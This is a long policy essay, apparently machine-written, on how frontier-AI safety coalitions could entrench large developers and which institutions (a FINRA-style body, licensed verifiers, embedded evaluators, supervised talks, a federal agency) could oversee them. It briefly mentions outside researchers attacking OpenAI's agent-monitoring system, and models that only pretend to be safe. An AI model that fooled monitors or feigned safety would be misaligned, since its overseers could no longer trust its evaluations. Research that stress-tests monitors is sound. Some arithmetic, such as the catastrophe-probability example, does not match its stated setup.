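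Large developers can afford to campaign for whatever policies they want. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that supports AI regulation. A rival network, whose backers include Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $100 million to resist strict state laws. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing models and on job losses. The opposing sides' spending partly cancels out, but an open-weight developer with 50 employees has no comparable way to influence policy.

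### What happened after Europe's privacy law

No coalition of AI developers has existed long enough for anyone to measure its effect on competition. The nearest evidence comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018 and applied to companies of almost every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors.

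In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, and concentration in the market rose by 17 percent. Economists measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Three suppliers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If their shares change to 60, 25 and 15 percent, the score rises 17 percent to 4,450.

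Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. These results are evidence that regulation can favour large companies, but not that the advantage always lasts.

GDPR may have done more lasting damage to new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It attributed the disappearance of about a third of existing apps to the law, and found that releases of new apps fell by half afterwards. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but nobody can be sure which of the apps that were never released would have become popular.

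Size thresholds would not fully protect small companies from losing customers to larger ones. The websites could be liable for what their suppliers did with visitors' data, so they had a reason to keep the suppliers that looked safest, which were usually the well-known ones. Similarly, if a bank's lawyers insist on suppliers with the coalition's certificate, an AI start-up that is exempt from every audit would still have to pay for one or lose the customer. A coalition could reduce this danger by offering small companies the same certificate at a price they can afford.

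The comparison also has limits, because the GDPR is a law that binds millions of businesses, while AI coalitions are voluntary and have so far consisted of a few very large companies. Website owners could also drop a small supplier quickly, but a company that has built its software around an AI model would find it harder to switch.

### How concentrated would AI be without a coalition?

Frontier AI would have few competitors even if nobody had ever signed a pledge, because computing power is so expensive. A rough calculation shows what it costs to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2024, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so

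10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that computing time would cost about $139 million. Newer chips would lower this figure, but it excludes staff, data and failed experiments. The hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million would add about a seventh to the computing cost of one such model. It would be trivial for Anthropic, which has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion.

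Companies with enough money or ingenuity have still entered the market. Musk started xAI in 2023, and it was competing with the leading developers within two years, though this took billions of dollars. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time, apparently at a much lower cost. A coalition would do the most harm if it blocked challengers like these, because a company that could never have raised the money to compete loses nothing when entry becomes more expensive.

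A pacing agreement's effect on competition depends on its terms. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower. If both halve their speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present position, and by then the leader is as far ahead in capability as before. If they agree on a ceiling instead, the leader waits there while the follower catches up in six months, and a newcomer can catch up too. A ceiling of the kind OpenAI proposes could therefore weaken the leader's position for as long as it lasted.

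Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want companies and countries to keep competing under shared limits, because they see competition as a counterweight to concentrated power. But they also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. A company with 300 safety researchers could probably do that sooner than one with ten, and would pull ahead again each time the limits were raised. A public laboratory that helped small developers prepare their evidence would reduce this advantage.

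Having fewer competitors may also make AI safer. In most of the race models, including Gan's, the chance of catastrophe rises as more labs join. A coalition that kept rivals out could therefore both protect the public and enrich its members. Customers would pay higher prices, and a handful of executives would hold more power over a technology that may become very powerful. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how dangerous the race is. Sacks and Amodei disagree about that far more than about how fixed costs affect small companies.

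### Good motives and bad effects

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how the same law can please people with opposite motives. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell illegal alcohol without competition. An AI developer can have both kinds of motive at once. Amodei may be sincerely afraid of what AI could do and also run a company that gains from the rules he proposes.

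Amodei's sincerity about safety is hard to test and matters less than it seems. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf replies that Amodei puts his ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Both can be true. AI Central notes that under the rule of reason, a court can find that an agreement harms competition without deciding that its members were lying about safety. Sincere members may even be slower to notice the harm, because they are confident that their rules are good for everybody.

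Researchers can measure entrenchment more easily than motives, although each sign of it might have an innocent explanation.

| How a coalition might entrench its members | What researchers could measure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Audit costs by company size, and sales of start-ups just below the threshold | Founders who want to cash in |
| Control of tests | Whether outsiders fail the coalition's tests more often than independent ones | The independent tests miss real dangers |
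| Exclusive access | How quickly members and outsiders repair similar flaws | Members have larger security teams |
| Shared ownership | Whether companies compete less for customers of the developers they partly own | They sell different products |
| Influence over laws | How much of a law's wording first appeared in members' drafts | Both borrowed from the same experts |

The entry of new companies is probably the best overall measure of entrenchment. The projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030 offers a rough benchmark, and researchers could count how many of those models come from companies that did not exist when the coalition began. If chips keep getting cheaper and almost all of the models still come from the original members, entrenchment becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers would also need independent safety tests of members' and outsiders'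 models to tell whether customers stayed because the members' models were safer or because the coalition had left customers no alternative.

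## Who could run a coalition without its members controlling it?

A coalition needs someone to write its rules, check that members follow them and punish those that don't. By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed that developers should not do all of this themselves. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could restrict access to dangerous ones. They had different bodies in mind, and other people have suggested more.

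Any of these bodies could fail in two ways. Checkers may go easy on the companies they assess, especially if they compete for those companies' business. Established developers may also use the rules to shut out rivals.

| Institution | Who writes the standard | Who pays the checker | Who can punish | How a newcomer gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-run body | Members | Members | Members, by expulsion | Existing members admit it |
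| Self-regulatory organization | A board of industry and independent members, under an agency | The industry, through fees or a levy | The organization, with appeals to the agency and the courts | By building a capable enough model |
| Licensed private verifiers | Verifiers, within the state's criteria | The company they assess | The state, by removing a verifier's licence | It hires any licensed verifier |
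| Embedded evaluators | Mostly the developer, in its own commitments | Donors or the developer | Nobody, except through bad publicity | It finds an evaluator willing to come |
| Government-supervised talks | Companies, with officials present | Usually nobody, as there is no checker | Officials, by ending the talks | Officials invite it |
| Statutory agency | The agency, under an act of Congress | Taxpayers or the industry | The agency and the courts | It meets the same legal duties as everyone else |

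### An industry body under a federal agency

The Frontier Model Forum has little protection against either failure, because its members pay for it and sit on its board. It can still pass on warnings, since doing so doesn't require an independent judge. But even INPO, the nuclear operators' much stronger industry body, had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new standards body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier-class models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.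 Less capable models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but in early December it was still a proposal. Days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

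Both plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA uses its members' fees to write and enforce rules, watch the markets for manipulation, license brokers and settle disputes. It can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage. Most firms that deal with the public must belong, so expulsion usually ends their business.

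FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can change FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes or refuses to admit. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body would probably face the same limit on expelling members.

FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public database to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, and found that about 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another in the industry within a year. Nobody knows how many would have cheated customers without FINRA, and the database did let customers look up an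 adviser's past. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with the SEC's backing. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) quotes this judgment and adds that FINRA enforces laws Congress has built up over nearly a century. An AI body would have no comparable set of laws to enforce.

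If one body tested everyone, developers could not shop around for an easier test. The greater risk is that the largest companies would influence that body. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would provide most of the money, and developers would help write the early tests, which would give them a head start in passing. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually, but a newcomer could be at a disadvantage until then. If passing became compulsory before then, the newcomer's model could be kept off the market.

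*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes more detailed protections against control by members. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, compared with FINRA's split of 12 to 10. Developers would elect the industry members together, so no company would have a guaranteed seat. The supervising agency would decide which developers must join, because existing members would have an interest in setting the membership rules in their own favor. If the board missed a deadline for writing a rule, the agency could write it.

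Thomas would fund the body with a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. He estimates a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. A staff of 200 would then cost about $200 million, which a 0.1 percent levy on $200 billion of computing sales would cover. Because many companies would each pay a little, no developer could threaten to withdraw a large part of the budget.

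Thomas would require candidates for independent seats to win a majority among the industry members and a majority among the independents. This protection would help the board work together, but it could backfire because it would also let the companies block their sharpest critics. Under his plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow rules set by the agency but have no vote, whereas Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board.

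### Verifiers who compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a competitive alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of keeping their clients safe, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

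Private regulators could also compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, faced this accusation after the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers choose the agencies and pay for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors, and its ratings rose to Moody's level once it charged issuers too.

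More competition seems to have made the problem worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

Hadfield and Clark's remedy, judging verifiers by their clients' results, works best for frequent accidents. Suppose a lenient verifier has five clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them has one in ten years is

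0.99⁵⁰ = about 61 percent

So the government would probably see a spotless record and renew the licence. It would need its own inspectors to repeat some of the verifier's work, which is why Bova and colleagues' model of such a market with vigilant incentives depends on government inspectors.

California has adopted a much looser version. The original SB 813 might have protected developers from liability for models that a private organisation had certified, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. *SB 813* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) describes another version, which would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026 includes neither the liability protection nor the commission.

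Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in judging AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers.

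A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying only for a favourable report, though the developer can still hire a friendlier verifier next year. The state can suspend or remove verifiers for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or doubtful competence, but the effect will depend largely on how closely officials monitor them.

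SB 813 doesn't directly exclude anyone, because participation is voluntary for developers. But the working groups that help identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as safety experts. If business customers later insist on an audit, newcomers will have to pass one that the companies with engineers in those groups may have shaped. The agency can also consult start-ups, but the law lets it decide when that is appropriate.

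A companion law, AB 1405, has more force. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor mainly has to pay a fee and describe its services, qualifications and methods. Registration therefore does not certify competence, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse the auditors. The public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who report it.

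AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work and from having business relationships, other than ordinary payment for an audit, that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An individual auditor may not look for a job at the audited company during the audit but could apply as soon as it ends, because legislators dropped an earlier rule against taking such a job in the following 12 months. The audit report goes to the company and must list any important information that the auditor could not see. In 2025 the responsible agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

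### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can follow a company's decisions as it makes them, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The researchers received company computers and office space, and could talk to staff much as colleagues would. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

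METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, does narrow reviews and needs approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

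METR has also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking it and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* (2026). Outsiders with good access can evidently find problems that a company has missed.

On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published a review of how fast the company was improving its models. It estimated that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, partly because of help from AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace, so METR was willing to publish a finding that its host might not have liked.

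But the same review showed how much a company can still hide. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster, which would increase the danger (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot tell which led to a particular redaction. The review was separate from the embedded programme and began before it, so it is only indirect evidence of how embedding will work.

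In a post reported by Bolt, David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent" and called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", but he gave no details there. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people in AI safety often know each other and move between the same few organisations. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. It had recently raised commitments of about $71 million, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. But it accepts free use of the companies' models and could not do much of its work without their cooperation. A developer that can end METR's access may therefore have some of the influence that a bond issuer has over a rating agency.

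Anthropic's other main evaluator has a clearer conflict. The consulting company Accenture will assess Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In December 2025, Accenture announced that it would train about 30,000 staff on Claude, sell services based on it, and give it to tens of thousands of its own developers. Finding a serious fault in Claude could therefore damage another part of Accenture's business. That relationship might disqualify Accenture from an audit under AB 1405.

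Defenders of such arrangements can reply that there are few alternatives. An evaluator has to understand frontier models well enough to notice when one is only pretending to be safe, and most people with that knowledge have worked at or with the leading companies. Much of the evidence is also secret. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access in return for public conclusions. This is a good argument for admitting METR, but not for letting Anthropic choose its own evaluators, since a public body could pick from the same small pool of experts.

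Expertise also doesn't make up for having too few evaluators. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the officials who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that big banks get whole teams of examiners (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). A law that required even six evaluators at each of 30 developers would create demand for 180 people with rare skills. The largest companies could probably attract them first, and a newcomer might have to delay its model because no evaluator was free.

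### Safety talks under official supervision

Developers could start talking under supervision before Congress creates a new body. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue for structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 contains a procedure for competitors to make agreements that national defence requires. Federal officials sponsor the agreement and chair the meetings, which are transcribed, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor what the companies do. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

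Thomas suggests using the same law to set up an early version of his self-regulatory body, which would write testing guidelines for a federal agency to approve. The government could then buy only from developers that followed the guidelines. A president could do this without waiting for Congress, though it is uncertain whether a slowdown would qualify.

Official supervision makes it harder for the companies to agree on prices during the talks, but evaluators would still need to check whether they keep their safety promises afterwards. Officials would also decide who attends, and an administration might exclude a company it was fighting, as the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in 2026. A small developer with no lobbyists might not hear about the meetings in time. Publishing the minutes, with dangerous technical details removed, would help.

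### A public agency

An agency created by law would not depend on developers' consent. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up an expert agency that could require safety testing, protect competition and prevent the misuse of personal data. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers would not address older problems, such as concentration in the cloud computing and search markets that AI companies rely on. An agency with a duty to protect competition would at least have to consider whether a safety rule was shutting out small companies.

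According to Coin Insider, Amodei's June proposal for compulsory testing covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and copies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA shows how much power an agency can have, but also how it can come to rely on the companies it regulates. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later concluded that the FAA had delegated too much.

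Thomas doubts that Congress would let an agency pay engineers $1 million a year. An agency that pays less could hire outside evaluators for the difficult technical work and make the final decision itself. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice a bad evaluation.

A president could also interfere. Thomas notes that after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A president could therefore use an agency's power to block a model to punish a company for its politics. Thomas argues that a private board would be better protected, because the president could not dismiss its members. But if a government agency must approve the board's rules, the president can still influence the board through that agency.

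Public regulators sometimes compete for business too. Before the financial crisis, an American lender could choose its regulator by choosing what kind of bank to be, and some regulators were funded by fees from the lenders they supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Critics accused that office of attracting lenders through leniency, and Congress voted to abolish it in 2010. If several agencies could certify AI models, developers would have the same reason to choose the most lenient one.

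### Safeguards and their costs

Some protections would help no matter which institution runs the coalition. The coalition could admit any developer that meets published criteria, so that members could not vote to exclude a competitor. But it then could not refuse a company it distrusts, so the criteria would have to be strict enough to keep careless companies out. Publishing the criteria would also make it easier to build a model that passes without being safe. The organisers could announce what they test and keep the questions secret, but a developer that failed would then need another way to learn what went wrong.

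The most valuable change would probably be to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. When researchers made this change for pollution auditors in Gujarat, false reports fell by 80 percent. Twenty evaluators for each of six developers, at $500,000 per person a year, would cost $60 million, or 0.03 percent of revenue if the six companies together earned $200 billion. The companies would find this expense easier to accept than having to share their secrets with people they didn't choose. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target, so part of the money would have to go to security.

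Companies may resist this change. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, although Amodei has said publicly that states should mostly be free to go further. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

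A cheaper protection is to rotate assessors and compare their findings. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared state and federal supervisors who took turns examining the same American banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded them almost twice as often. A coalition that rotated evaluators could spot a lenient one in the same way. But each new team would need months to learn how the company works, and with so few developers, it might take years to tell leniency from chance. The coalition could also adopt the rule that California dropped and bar evaluators from joining a company for a year after assessing it, though it might have to pay them more to accept this.

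The coalition could send all safety reports to a separate staff, so that it can share warnings without helping members coordinate their business plans. The staff would remove release dates, customer names and other commercial details, then tell members about the danger and the remedy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly advises companies to define joint work narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. Screening reports this way would delay warnings and make them less detailed. Engineers may be unable to reproduce a fault if the staff have removed the details of the model that had it.

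Duties that grow with a company's size would protect newcomers, but a small developer with a dangerous model might face only light checks. Officials could be allowed to impose the full rules on such a company, but investors in start-ups would then have less certainty. Thomas suggests a narrower power that would let the agency designate individual companies clearly set up to avoid the rules.

Any developer that fails a test should be able to appeal to people who work for none of its rivals. Without a deadline, an appeal may not help the developer much. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month and cannot release its only model until it wins its appeal. A six-month case would cost it $120 million even if the assessor was wrong. A decision within 30 days would cut that to $20 million, but the judges would have less time to examine a model that might be dangerous. The coalition could keep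 the model off the market during those 30 days and compensate the developer if it won.

Finally, the coalition's special powers could expire unless Congress or the supervising agency renewed them. Agreements under the Defense Production Act, for example, last five years. Members would then have to justify any antitrust protection again after the technology and the market had changed. But as the expiry date approached, members would have less future benefit to lose by cheating, and skilled evaluators might leave for more secure jobs. Officials could limit both problems by deciding on renewal a year early and keeping penalties for past breaches in force after the agreement ends.
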